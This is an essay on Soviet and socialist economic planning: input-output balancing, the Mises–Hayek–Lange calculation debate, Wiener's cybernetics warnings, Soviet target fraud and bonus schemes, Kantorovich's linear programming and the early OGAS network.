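# Socialist cybernetic planning and proposals for AI-run economies

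## What a planned economy asks a computer to do

Central planning means deciding what an economy produces, and with which resources, through a common plan instead of market exchange. The planner, which may be a person, an office or a program, has to decide how much coal, steel, cement and bread the country makes, which enterprises make them and who receives them. These decisions have to be consistent with each other, because nearly all of these goods are used to make others on the list.

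Socialists have several times proposed giving this work to computers. Soviet scientists designed a national network for it, OGAS, in the 1960s. Chile built a smaller system, Project Cybersyn, in the early 1970s, and recent proposals rely on artificial intelligence. The speed of the machines matters, but so do the goals their designers gave them and who could check and correct them. People in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what humans intend, have much the same worries about goals and oversight.

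### Balancing an economy by hand

Soviet planners drew up a "material balance" for each important product, a sheet with its sources on one side and its uses on the other. Steel could come from domestic mills, imports or inventory, as Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017) explains. It could go to a factory as an input, into new capital equipment, to consumers, abroad, or back into inventory. The two sides had to be equal, and the sheet had to agree with the orders sent to each enterprise. In 1973 Gosplan, the state planning commission, balanced 1,943 items this way, covering 70 percent of industrial production, according to P2P Foundation's *Material Balance Planning in the Central Planning System of the Soviet Union*.

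But the sheets depend on one another. Suppose making a unit of steel takes 0.5 units of coal, and making a unit of coal takes 0.1 units of steel. Final users, such as households or exporters, want 50 units of coal and 90 of steel. If the planner orders exactly that, the steel mills use 45 of the coal and the mines use 5 of the steel, which leaves too little of both for the final users. The planner raises both targets to 95. But making the extra steel takes more coal, and making the extra coal takes more steel, so the planner has to raise the targets again.

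| Round | Coal target | Steel target |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 90 |
| 1 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| 3 | 99.75 | 99.75 |
| 4 | 99.875 | 99.975 |

The corrections shrink, and the targets approach 100 each for coal and steel. At that level the mills use 50 coal, leaving 50, and the mines use 10 steel, leaving 90.

Algebra gets there in one step. Write x for the list of total outputs, d for the list of final demands, and A for the input-output table, which shows how much of each product goes into one unit of every other product. Total output has to cover what industry uses up plus what final users want:

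x = Ax + d

In the example, this stands for two equations, coal = 0.5 × steel + 50 and steel = 0.1 × coal + 90. Substituting the second into the first gives 0.95 × coal = 95, so coal is 100 and steel is also 100. The principle is the same with thousands of products, and a computer's most basic task in a planned economy is to calculate the solution, x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where I is the matrix counterpart of the number one.

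Manove and Weitzman's *Aggregation for Material Balances* (1978) treated the hand method as a slow way of solving the same equation. In their model, each industry receives a target and orders the inputs it needs from its suppliers. The total orders each supplier receives become its next target, so nobody has to know all of A. The error shrinks towards zero in any economy that can produce more than it uses up. They tested this on a 19-sector Soviet table for 1966, starting from random targets first scaled to balance in the aggregate. About 22 percent of the imbalance remained after one round, 3.5 percent after two, and less than 1 percent after three.

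Manove and Weitzman stressed that this encouraging result came only from a model. Real planners could not work with every item, since there were at least hundreds of thousands, so they planned in tons of steel and ignored the thousands of types and grades. Western studies reviewed by Markevich and Gregory found the real process confusing, often late, and limited to relatively few commodities. Better algebra could not have fixed the figures either, because managers expected high targets and so over-ordered inputs and under-reported what their plants could make, as Lin describes in *Material Balances*. When shortages came, planners left official prices alone and cut deliveries to low-priority sectors, usually the ones that served consumers.

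Even with honest figures, the equation takes d as given, so someone still has to decide what people should get. A also holds only one recipe for each product, so the equation cannot be used to choose between two ways of making steel. To make that choice, the planner needs an objective function, the quantity that an optimizing system is set to maximize or minimize.

### The calculation debate

The argument over whether a planner could make such choices sensibly is older than the electronic computer. Economists call it the calculation debate, and it concerns whether an economy without markets in capital goods (machines, mines, railways) can allocate its resources rationally.

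The debate began in Vienna after the First World War. According to Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the economist Otto Neurath argued that the war had shown that a government could plan a complex economy from the centre, and that money would become unnecessary. Planners would instead calculate in kind, using physical quantities of labour and materials.

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), Ludwig von Mises replied that this could not work. He granted that a socialist state could let citizens trade consumer goods, even for money, and that its administrators might know exactly which goods people needed most. But they could not put a value on the means of production, because the community owns all of these, so nobody buys or sells them and no prices form. Mises gave the example of a new railway, which will make some transport cheaper but take labour,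 iron, coal and machines to build. Without a common unit, the planner cannot compare the savings with the costs to decide whether the railway is worth building, and so falls back on "vague estimates".

Mises also rejected hours of labour, a seemingly obvious choice of common unit. In his example, two goods each take ten hours to produce in all. One needs eight hours of direct work and two units of a raw material, each of which takes an hour to produce; the other needs nine hours of direct work and one unit. Their labour totals are equal, but the first good uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce. He added that an hour of skilled work and an hour of simple work have no fixed rate of exchange until somebody values what they produce.

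This is a strong argument against planning with only physical quantities. Planners can use the equation x = Ax + d to calculate how much steel a railway requires, but not to decide whether to build the railway. The argument is weaker as a proof that planning is impossible, because Mises conceded that an economy in which nothing ever changed could do without calculation, and a useful price may not have to come from a sale between owners.

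Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had shown that the right prices for a socialist economy are the solution to a large set of simultaneous equations. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations in practice. In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a Central Planning Board could find the prices by trial and error, without solving the equations. The board would announce prices for inputs, more or less at random at first. Managers would take those prices as given, keep their costs as low as possible and expand until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would then raise the price of whatever ran short and lower the price of whatever piled up, and keep adjusting until supply met demand.

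The American economist Robert Heilbroner recalled that Lange seemed to his generation to have won, because the planning board only had to watch its warehouses. In 1990 Heilbroner wrote that Mises had been right after all. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024), which sides with Mises, describes both the early impression and Heilbroner's later judgment.

Hayek made two further objections. In one, from 1940, he asked why managers would follow the board's rules and what would stop them from cheating. According to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Hayek thought the scheme would need a large number of controllers to verify every manager's calculations and work out what other methods would have cost.

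The second objection, the knowledge objection, goes deeper. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argued that the economists' equations start from data that no single mind ever has. Much of what matters in production is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine that stands idle this week, a surplus stock, or a ship about to sail half empty. The people on the spot have this knowledge, but it cannot reach a central office as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in quality and location, as planning in tons of steel does. Prices get around the problem. If a source of tin fails, or someone finds a new use for tin, its price rises, and thousands of users economize without knowing which of the two happened. Later writers in this tradition add that much of the knowledge is unspoken, and that competition creates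 part of it, since firms often learn their own costs only by trying.

Hayek wrote that even a planner who had all the data would need something like prices, a number attached to each scarce resource to express its importance for the whole economy. Mathematical methods can compute such numbers, called shadow prices, without a market.

In his last essay, *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange thought that technology had settled the matter. He wrote that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He now saw the market as "a computing device of the preelectronic age", and not a very good one, because it is slow, swings back and forth, and may never reach equilibrium, although his 1936 essay had assumed that it would. Each price change also makes some people richer and others poorer, which a calculation inside a computer does not.

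Lange saw limits to what computers could do in planning. He admitted that some problems would be too large for any computer, and consumer goods would stay on a market that had to confirm the computer's forecasts. He thought computers would be most useful for planning long-term investment, where today's prices are a poor guide. The planner would set an objective function, and the computer would do the calculation. His one example of an objective, given in brackets, was the growth of national income over some period.

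Lange answered the objection that there are too many equations, but not the one Hayek raised in 1945, about where the numbers in the equations come from. He also didn't address how the size of the problem depends on how finely planners describe the economy. In his foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises, Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist and critic of planning, repeated a quip by his colleague Nikolai Fedorenko that, with the help of computers, a complete, balanced and checked plan for next year would be ready in 30,000 years. Lange's estimate of a second and Fedorenko's of 30,000 years can both be fair if Lange had broad categories in mind and Fedorenko had millions of product variants.

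### Feedback, and Wiener's two warnings

Lange described the market as a servo-mechanism, a device that corrects its own deviations. The language came from cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organizations steer themselves by feedback. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. The name comes from the Greek *kybernetes*, which means both steersman and governor, and the physicist André-Marie Ampère had already used a French version for the art of government (Tangherlini 2008, *A brief etymology of cybernetics*).

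Feedback means that a system measures the result of its last action and uses that measurement to decide what to do next. A thermostat compares the temperature of the room with a setting, turns on the heat if the room is too cold, and measures again. Lange's board does the same with prices and stocks. Such a loop needs a goal, a measurement and a way to act, and it can fail at any of them. A late measurement alone can keep a furnace running after the room is warm, or lead farmers to plant for last year's price and glut the market.

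About two months later, Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician, applied the idea to a whole state. Reviewing Wiener's book in *Le Monde* of 28 December 1948, he imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect information, for instance on production and the market, work out how events would probably develop, and find the most favourable decision. Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010) notes that hardly any computers existed when Dubarle wrote, and none in France. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints the review.

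Dubarle was fascinated and alarmed. He thought a state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game, and could leave everyone else to choose between ruin and cooperation with the plan. He also doubted that it would work, because people change their behaviour in response to the results, which changes the rules of the game during play. He thought the predictions could stay stable only if the mass of players remained ignorant or agreed to leave their decisions to a privileged few.

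Wiener (1950) quoted the article at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* but saw the danger elsewhere. He thought the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He feared that some group of people would use it to increase their control over everyone else, or that leaders would govern by techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. The second danger doesn't require a computer. Wiener counted bureaus, armies and corporations as machines of flesh and blood whenever they use people as cogs, and by that standard Gosplan was a machine before it owned a computer.

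His second warning concerned machines that do what they are told. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes checkers programs that learned from experience and beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Humans might in principle understand everything such a machine does, but too late. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. If we use a machine that we cannot effectively interrupt, Wiener wrote, we had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

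That factory has two problems. The instruction leaves out whether anyone wants the bottles. This is a specification problem, the difficulty of stating an objective so that pursuing it produces what people want. The owner also finds out half a year late, which is an oversight problem, the difficulty of checking what a system or its subordinates are doing and correcting them in time. Wiener's sentence connects the two because it is about machines we cannot interrupt. An owner who walks through the warehouse every morning can notice the effects of a badly worded instruction and correct it before it does much damage.

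Markets also have a specification problem, as Mises acknowledged. He wrote that someone calculating the profit on a waterworks can count the tourists it will drive away but not the beauty of the waterfall it spoils. This did not trouble him much, because people can see the waterfall and weigh its beauty separately. A program that maximizes one number leaves out such considerations unless somebody adds them.

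Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people or machines are rewarded for raising it. If a foreman is paid by the bottle, the count goes up whether or not the bottles hold water. Soviet managers who hid their capacity distorted their figures in the other direction, reporting less than they could produce because next year's target depended on the number.

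The same questions apply to every case, from the Soviet ministries to an AI planner. What goals did its designers give it? Who could see what it was doing, and stop or correct it in time? Were its measures still informative once people's pay or careers depended on them?

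## Soviet plan targets and the search for something to maximize

### Bad meat, borrowed butter and roofless flats

For a Soviet manager, the plan was in practice a few numerical targets. Planners usually set targets for industry, construction and transport in rubles of output at fixed plan prices, and targets for food and timber by weight or volume. A factory director who missed the monthly output target by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and in some cases as much as 200 percent.

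The usual illustration of where this led is a folk tale about a nail factory that meets a target in tons by making a few gigantic nails, but there are also documented cases. *Forging Success* (Harrison 2009) uses court and party records from formerly closed archives. They include summaries of 59 trials from 1946 and 1947, and 88 complaints from 1943 to 1962 that the Communist Party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members, found to be justified.

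In 1960, local officials in Kalinin province had to buy a planned weight of meat from farms. Because the target was set by weight, they could count nearly 20 tons of inedible meat toward it. They hoped to protect themselves by selling much of this meat back to the farms that had supplied it.

Two years earlier another part of the province, Krasnyi Kholm, was running short of its target of 38.4 tons of dairy products. Local leaders told a dozen farm managers to pool their cash and send people to buy dairy products from shops and depots in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms bought a ton and a half and sold it to the state as part of their plan, so it appeared twice in the statistics. They lost money, since the state paid less than the shops charged, and families in those towns had less butter to buy.

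Housing targets had a similar effect on a larger scale. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev's government promised to end the urban housing shortage within 10 to 12 years, and cities came under pressure for quick results. In the last days of December 1960 the leaders of Cheliabinsk, in the Urals, accepted as finished 36 apartment blocks that lacked floors, plaster, heating and running water, and in some cases a roof. Repairs to the housing the city had added in the two previous years cost 27 million rubles. In 1959 the city executive had also illegally cut its own construction plan, failed to complete even the reduced plan properly, and shared out a million-ruble bonus for completing it.

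In other cases producers met their targets without delivering anything. In November 1960 the Ukrainian government, short of potatoes for its industrial east, let farms meet their quotas with certificates for potatoes they would deliver in spring. Officials and farm managers in Ovruch wrote certificates for 2,000 tons, and the state procurement office paid 340 rubles a ton. By spring the potatoes were gone, so the farms "bought them back" at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. On paper the farms had met their plan, and the procurement office had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the planned margin. The farms lost 720,000 rubles, and the workers in the east went without the potatoes.

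Russians called such fictional additions *pripiski*, or add-ons. They did the most damage in the Riazan affair. In December 1958 Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per head by 1965, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party secretary of Riazan province, made ambitious promises, and Khrushchev endorsed them in public. Farms slaughtered their stock, including horses, which produced more meat that year but left less for the next. Officials also counted future deliveries as already made, and counted the same meat again as it moved between provinces. By October 1960 Riazan's collective farms had 2.6 million rubles in the bank and owed 350 million. Larionov shot himself, and the scandal disgraced several other regional leaders.

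Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, treats this behaviour as an instance of Goodhart's law. A planner who orders a hundred loaves gives the bakery a reason to cut corners. The planner responds with more detailed guidelines, which lead to cleverer cheating and more bureaucracy. This account fits the bad meat well, because a target in tons doesn't measure whether the meat is edible. It fits Cheliabinsk less well, because the city's leaders were already breaking the law when they accepted those flats. A more detailed definition of a finished flat would have made little difference while the people who signed the papers shared the bonus.

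Oversight also failed at higher levels, because provincial officials built their careers on fulfilled plans too. Tank factory no. 255 in Cheliabinsk reported its August 1943 plan as complete on 31 August but actually completed it on 15 September, which left it far behind for September. The provincial party secretary knew, and told the director to catch up quietly. On 2 October the factory reported 100.3 percent for September, a figure it did not reach until mid-October, and a few days later it won third prize in a national competition. The workers knew they hadn't earned the prize and began to grumble, which is probably how the scheme was discovered.

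The average fraud came to 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party investigations, but these figures cover only frauds that someone caught and thought worth recording, which small ones rarely were. Former Soviet officials and managers told Western researchers that minor padding was routine and large falsification rare and dangerous. Harrison infers from the size of the frauds in the files that a vast number of petty ones must have gone unreported. He also thinks that some big ones escaped detection, since conspiracies of three to five people turn up less often than expected. Groups of that size perhaps had enough members to cover for each other but few enough to maintain trust.

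Harrison's cases of cheating come in waves, with peaks during the war, in 1952 and in 1960. The British economist Alec Nove had hoped that cheating stayed constant from year to year, which would have made output figures too high but left growth rates about right. The 1960 peak was the biggest, and the control commission admitted that it had failed to follow up the warnings. Outside two short crackdowns, the party mostly tolerated such offences. Managers had to break some rules to fulfil any plan, and their superiors often couldn't tell whether they did so for the cause or for a bonus.

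### The ratchet, and a bonus for telling the truth

A manager with an easy target was tempted to beat it only slightly, because Soviet planners tended to base next year's target on this year's result, a habit economists call the ratchet. Suppose a factory has a target of 80 and could make 100. Making 81 or 82 is much safer than making 100, which would earn the factory one good bonus and then a target of about 100 that it would miss the first time a machine broke down.

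Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, separates two problems with plan targets. Before planners set a target, the manager wants to persuade them that the factory can't do much. Afterward, the manager wants to avoid beating the target by a conspicuous margin. Dropping targets and paying for output alone would leave planners without the rough advance estimate they need of what each factory will make. A machine builder has little use for steel it didn't plan for, and has to stop work if the steel it expected doesn't arrive.

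In 1971 the Soviet government began to introduce a three-stage bonus scheme that dealt with the first problem. The planners first gave the enterprise a provisional target and a provisional bonus. The enterprise then chose its own target, higher or lower, and its planned bonus rose or fell with the choice. At the end of the year the planners compared output with the chosen target, adding to the bonus for each unit above the target and subtracting for each unit below.

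For example, a factory might have a provisional target of 80 units but be able to make 100. It earns 2 points for each unit it adds to its target and 1 point for each unit it produces above its new target, and it loses 3 points for each unit it falls short. If it makes 100 units whatever target it announces, its points on top of the provisional bonus are as follows.

| Announced target | Points for the announcement | Points for the result | Total |
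|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | +20 | 20 |
| 90 | 20 | +10 | 30 |
| 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 110 | 60 | −30 | 30 |
| 120 | 80 | −60 | 20 |

Managers earn the most by announcing the output they can deliver. They get 2 points for each unit they promise and deliver, but only 1 for each unit they deliver without promising it. Each unit they promise but can't deliver earns 2 points and then loses 3, for a net loss of 1. The scheme works as long as the reward for a promised unit lies between the reward for an unpromised one and the penalty for a missing one. Official instructions called for gaps of at least 30 percent on either side.

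Real managers don't know exactly what they will produce. Suppose this manager is considering whether to announce one more unit. If output turns out high enough to cover it, the gain is 2 − 1 = 1 point. If not, the loss is 3 − 2 = 1 point. With gain and loss equal, the manager should keep raising the target until the chance of meeting it has fallen to one half. Weitzman's general result, with *a* for the surprise reward, *b* for the promise reward and *c* for the penalty, is

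probability of meeting the chosen target = (c − b) / (c − a)

If the planners raise the penalty from 3 to 5, this becomes (5 − 2) / (5 − 1), or three quarters, and the manager makes a more cautious promise. So the planners can choose how reliable promises are. Weitzman thought the three numbers should reflect what a promised unit, a surprise unit and a missing unit are worth to the rest of the economy. The penalty should be high for steel and other basic materials, because a shortage of them affects every industry that uses them. He found no sign that Soviet planners had seriously worked out how to set the numbers.

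Managers have reason to report honestly for only one year if the planners use this year's output as next year's provisional target. A factory that announces and makes 100 earns 40 points this year. Its provisional target then rises to 100, so the same work earns nothing extra next year or the year after. The manager is rewarded once for revealing what the factory can make, but must keep producing that amount every year.

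The designers of the scheme saw the danger and meant to fix each year's provisional target at the start of a five-year plan. This helps, but it moves the problem to the end of the plan. Suppose the provisional target stays at 80 for five years and the next plan is based on fifth-year output. A manager who announces and makes only 80 in the fifth year gives up 40 points but keeps the provisional target at 80 for the next plan. The manager can then earn 40 points in each of that plan's first four years, 160 in all, before holding back again. An honest manager would earn nothing extra in those years.

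Weitzman left this problem out of his formal analysis because it was "very messy", and said that the scheme would have to prove itself in practice. Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, extended the analysis to two periods, in which planners adjust their targets to past performance and the firm reacts. Grigoriadis says in lecture slides that the scheme failed in practice because of the ratchet, which he calls a general problem of commitment. Planners would have to promise to ignore what they had learned about a factory, and a manager has little reason to believe they will keep that promise when the new plan is due and the country is short of the product.

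The formula also rewards whatever number the planners enter, so a city that counts roofless flats can announce 100, count 100 and collect its 40 points. Weitzman assumed that the planners had one indicator and that the enterprise's inputs and mix of products were fixed. Soviet enterprises at the time had three main indicators (the value of output, the profit rate and labour productivity), and they could also raise their productivity figures dishonestly. In one of Harrison's cases, a cotton farm in Uzbekistan overstated its yields by not declaring some of its fields.

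### Kantorovich's prices without a market

No bonus formula can determine which number is worth raising. For a single workshop the answer may be obvious, and the mathematics of planning began with that easier case. In 1938 engineers from the laboratory of the Plywood Trust asked Leonid Kantorovich, a young mathematician in Leningrad, how to get the largest output from several veneer-cutting machines of differing productivity and several kinds of material. Kantorovich found a general method and published it in January 1939 in a booklet with a print run of a thousand copies (Boldyrev and Düppe 2020, *Programming the USSR*). It was the first systematic use in economics of what is now called linear programming, a method for finding the best value of a weighted sum when resources are limited.

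A small example shows how it works. A town makes bread and shoes. A batch of bread takes one hour of labour and two hours of machine time, and a batch of shoes takes two hours of labour and one hour of machine time. The town has 100 hours of labour and 110 hours of machine time. With x for batches of bread and y for batches of shoes, any possible plan has to satisfy

x + 2y ≤ 100 (labour)

2x + y ≤ 110 (machine time)

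Many plans fit within the town's resources, so the planner needs an objective function to choose between them. The simplest one gives one point for each batch of either product, so the computer maximizes x + y. Because all the relationships are straight lines, there is always a best plan at one of the corners, where the town either uses up a resource or stops making a product. Apart from making nothing, there are three corners to check.

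| Plan | Labour used | Machine time used | Score with equal weights | Score with shoes worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 bread, no shoes | 55 | 110 | 55 | 55 |
| 40 bread, 30 shoes | 100 | 110 | 70 | 130 |
| No bread, 50 shoes | 100 | 50 | 50 | 150 |

With equal weights, the best plan is 40 batches of bread and 30 of shoes, for a score of 70. With one more hour of labour, the town could make 39⅔ batches of bread and 30⅔ of shoes, raising the score to 70⅓. This increase of one third is the shadow price of labour. One more hour of machine time would also add one third.

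Nobody has charged or paid these shadow prices, but a planner can use them to do much of what Mises thought only a market could do. Suppose an engineer proposes a way of making shoes that takes only one hour of labour per batch but 2.5 hours of machine time. At shadow prices of a third of a point per hour for both labour and machine time, a batch costs about 1.17 points and is worth 1 point, so the planner should reject the method. Mises's planner could assess the railway with a longer version of the same calculation.

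But the prices also depend on the objective. Suppose shoes are counted as three times as valuable as bread, so the computer maximizes x + 3y. The best plan is then 50 batches of shoes and no bread. The shadow price of labour becomes 1.5, and that of machine time becomes zero because 60 hours of it now stand idle. The engineer's method uses resources worth 1.5 points to make a batch of shoes worth 3, and it would let the town produce 65 batches instead of 50. The method was wasteful under the earlier objective and is worthwhile under this one, though neither the method nor the town has changed.

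The change from one plan to the other is also abrupt. If shoes are worth 1.9 times as much as bread, the computer still chooses 40 bread and 30 shoes. At 2.1 times, it chooses no bread. A planner can prevent this by requiring at least 30 batches of bread, which gives 30 bread and 35 shoes, but then somebody has to think beforehand of bread and everything else people would miss.

Kantorovich soon saw that the method could apply to the whole country, and in 1942 he wrote a less mathematical account of it, which a friend sent to Gosplan. At a meeting there in 1943, the statistician Boris Yastremskii objected that the person who talked about an optimum was "the fascist Pareto", a dangerous thing to hear at the time. The official answer in 1944 was that Gosplan could not make any practical use of the proposals. Kantorovich left the subject alone until after Stalin's death, then tried again in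 1954 with the help of a vice-rector in Leningrad, who promised in a letter to the premier that the method would raise national output by at least 50 to 70 percent.

Gosplan's economists gave an ideological and a practical reason for refusing. In Marxist theory labour is the only source of value, but Kantorovich's method also puts a value on machines and land when they are scarce. He avoided the word "price", calling his numbers first "most expedient valuations" and later "objectively determined valuations", but his critics still saw the conflict with Marxist theory. They also argued that the method needed too much information and computing, which, as Boldyrev and Düppe point out, was also Hayek's complaint. They accepted it for planning transport and cutting materials, but only at the local and industrial level.

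That distinction was sensible, and not only because planning a whole country takes a larger calculation. Everyone in a plywood factory can agree that more plywood from the same wood is better, but a country makes bread, shoes and tanks, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give each.

### What should a whole economy maximize?

After Stalin, Soviet economists had to work out how an economy built for mobilization could deliver well-being and abundance (Feygin, 2017, *Reforming The Cold War State*). In 1963 the Academy of Sciences founded the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow, with Nikolai Fedorenko as its director. Two years later Kantorovich shared the Lenin Prize, despite protests from orthodox Marxists.

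The institute's main project was the System of Optimal Functioning of the Economy, or SOFE. It was meant to cover both making optimal plans at every level and carrying them out, and its models were meant to be the software of the OGAS network. Fedorenko (1973), in *On the Elaboration of a System of Optimal Functioning*, wanted optimal decisions everywhere, from the single enterprise up to Gosplan. Optimal decisions require something to maximize, and the institute's economists argued from about 1965 over what it should be. Ericson (2018), in *The Growth and Marcescence of SOFE*, lists the main candidates.

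Kantorovich and others left the choice to the political leadership. The leaders would fix the targets, or the proportions in which they wanted different goods, and the computer would calculate how to get the most out of the available resources. If they wanted one batch of shoes for each batch of bread, the town in the example could make 33⅓ of each. This keeps the mathematics simple, but the computer optimizes for whatever proportions the leaders choose, foolish or good, and the shadow prices reflect that choice.

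Viktor Novozhilov, an economist from Leningrad, proposed to minimize the total labour needed to produce a given list of final goods, which had the advantage of sounding Marxist. Katsenelinboigen, who had taken part in the debate before leaving the country, thought the drawbacks outweighed that advantage (*Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union*, 1986). The planner has to add up skilled and simple work, a difficulty Mises had already raised. And because the list of goods is given, the method can find the least laborious way to make 40 units of bread and 30 of shoes but can't determine whether people would prefer 30 of bread and 35 of shoes.

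Vasily Nemchinov, who had founded the laboratory from which the institute grew, wanted to base the objective on rational norms with a scientific basis. Experts would then decide much of what the leaders decided in Kantorovich's version. Science can provide some basis for food norms, since people need a certain amount of food, but it is harder to see how it could determine the right number of shoes or concerts.

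Viktor Volkonskii instead based his objective on users' demand, with feedback similar to a market's, so that its weights would change with what people wanted. This comes closest to letting the public correct the planner. The obvious drawback is that people with more rubles have more say. The objective also takes some of the choice away from the people who ran the economy. In *Talous ja politiikka sosialismissa*, Sutela distinguishes proposals to rationalize socialism, with an economy guided by fixed criteria, from proposals to reform it into a field of independent activities, and Volkonskii's criterion has elements of both.

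Several of these proposals were based on the idea that the economy should maximize the satisfaction of the people, or social utility. The idea was older than the institute. In a chapter of *Communist Planning versus Rationality*, edited by Kovács (2022), Andrei Belykh finds it in a January 1921 paper by Stanislav Strumilin, in which the planner would divide the year's total labour among different goods to maximize social utility. Strumilin became a leading Soviet economist but never reprinted the paper, and he criticized Kantorovich and Novozhilov in the 1960s.

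The economist Boris Brutskus had already made the main objection to such a scheme in 1920. He argued that planners can't fit production to needs without comparing the needs of different people, which is impossible without market prices. The argument overreaches a little, because market prices reflect what people will pay rather than what they need. A hungry person with no money doesn't affect the price of bread. But Brutskus was right that planners could not derive the utility function from anything they measured. Somebody had to decide how much one person's shoes counted against another's bread. The government exiled him in the autumn of 1922, after he had published his views.

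The institute made more progress with a narrower question, how to connect the goal of the whole economy with the goals of its parts. Katsenelinboigen considered this the group's main theoretical contribution. The centre calculates shadow prices from the overall objective and sends them to the enterprises, and each enterprise tries to maximize its profit at those prices. In the bread-and-shoes town, with equal weights, both products exactly cover their costs and the engineer's machine-intensive method makes a loss, so the manager rejects it without knowing anything about the national plan. But a manager who breaks even on both products has no reason to prefer 40 bread and 30 shoes to some other mix, so the centre must also send the quantities.

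Profit is a misleading target when prices are wrong. If official prices leave out the scarcity of machine time, the engineer's method appears to halve the cost of shoes, and a manager who works for profit will adopt it. Katsenelinboigen criticized the economists behind the 1965 Soviet reform for this reason. They wanted to make profit the main measure of an enterprise's work while the state kept setting prices by the labour theory of value, and he thought this could lead to economic disorder.

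He admitted just as frankly that his own side, the supporters of optimal planning, had tacitly assumed that enterprises would send the centre complete and accurate information about what they could produce. Managers like those in Harrison's files were supposed to fill in the table. A group under the control theorist Aleksandr Lerner tried to design incentives that would reward honest reporting, much as the 1971 bonus scheme did. After Lerner said he wished to emigrate to Israel, he lost his post and the work largely stopped.

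The planners' own numbers were not much better. Planners often made the coefficients for inputs, such as the steel needed for a tractor, deliberately optimistic to put pressure on the factories. According to Ericson, there were more than 400 million basic norms, far too many for anyone to take seriously, and the true ones kept changing with local circumstances in ways the centre could not know. Even for important products, the official balances in many cases covered only about 60 percent of output, because production was scattered among different ministries. A plan that a computer optimized using these figures would therefore not be optimal for the actual economy.

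### Why Gosplan said no

Gosplan did not want optimal plans. It regarded them as forecasts at best, whereas a Soviet plan was an order. Its staff used computers to process information and sometimes looked at optimization results in early discussions, but the results had no effect on the actual plan. For the long-term plan for 1976 to 1990, Gosplan built an input-output model with 18 sectors, broken down into a table of 260 products, but never worked the results into a plan. Between 1966 and 1978 the country installed almost 4,000 automated management systems, mostly in enterprises, on production lines and in regional organizations. Neither the model nor these systems required anyone to define a goal for the economy as a whole.

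Katsenelinboigen argues that the leadership funded an institute whose advice it didn't take because mathematics appealed to politicians who wanted some improvement without giving up any power. A market would have meant letting enterprises make their own decisions and perhaps choose their own managers, while a computer seemed to offer efficiency with the system of appointments intact. Liberal critics made the same point more harshly in the 1960s, calling the project a technocratic utopia and an attempt to build a golden cage. Katsenelinboigen largely agreed with them about politics, although he thought a reformed economy would need the mathematics too.

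The refusal probably had another reason, though it is harder to document. A published objective function would have let people check the plan against it. An official who wanted a steelworks in his own province would have had to explain why it scored badly. As long as the aims stayed vague, Gosplan and the ministries could settle such matters by bargaining.

Some of the ideas were tried. Economists used optimization to choose sites for cement plants in Central Asia, and various experiments gave enterprises financial targets or small changes in pricing rules. The experiments tended to work in what Ericson calls "hothouse" conditions, but they also disrupted the planned economy around them or shifted income in unintended ways, and the authorities closed them down. Any partial reform faces this difficulty, because an enterprise that follows shadow prices will want different inputs from the ones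 its suppliers have orders to make.

By the 1970s the enthusiasm was fading. Gosplan folded its department for mathematical methods into another one. Gosplan's journal published ten articles on the subject in 1972, eight in 1977 and two in 1979, then stopped publishing articles with mathematical formulas. In 1983 Konstantin Chernenko, who became Soviet leader the next year, attacked the institute in a speech on ideology, and in 1985 Valery Makarov, a former student of Kantorovich, replaced Fedorenko as director. Kovács judged that optimization never had a chance to show its strength at the national level in any communist country. The Soviet experience is therefore poor evidence of what a national optimal plan would have done, though much better evidence of how difficult it was to get one adopted or to get honest figures for it.

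Abel Aganbegyan, Nikolai Petrakov, Stanislav Shatalin and other economists who had worked on SOFE or argued over it became leading figures in perestroika, Mikhail Gorbachev's economic reforms. Ericson traces the main economic ideas of those reforms to their earlier work. Prices nevertheless remained under administrative control until 1991. Orekhovsky (2021) suggests that dogmatism and political caution were not the only reasons. He argues that both the Marxist economists and the mathematicians of SOFE believed they could discover objectively how prices should form.

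## OGAS, the Soviet plan for a national computer network

The models at Fedorenko's institute needed figures from enterprises all over the country, which in the early 1960s were sent on paper to statistics and planning offices that still used mechanical calculators dating from 1939. OGAS, the All-State Automated System, was a plan to replace the paper with a network of computers. Its promoters worked on it for two decades, but the country ended up with thousands of separate computer systems, few of which could exchange data.

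### Kitov's proposal

Anatoly Kitov, an engineer colonel in the army, was the first to have the idea of a national computer network. In 1952 he found Wiener's *Cybernetics* in a secret military library, when the Soviet press was already attacking the subject as a pseudoscience. Two years later he took charge of the Defence Ministry's computing centre. In January 1959 he wrote to Khrushchev, urging the country to develop computers. The letter reached Leonid Brezhnev, and the party approved a plan to build computers faster and use them in the economy.

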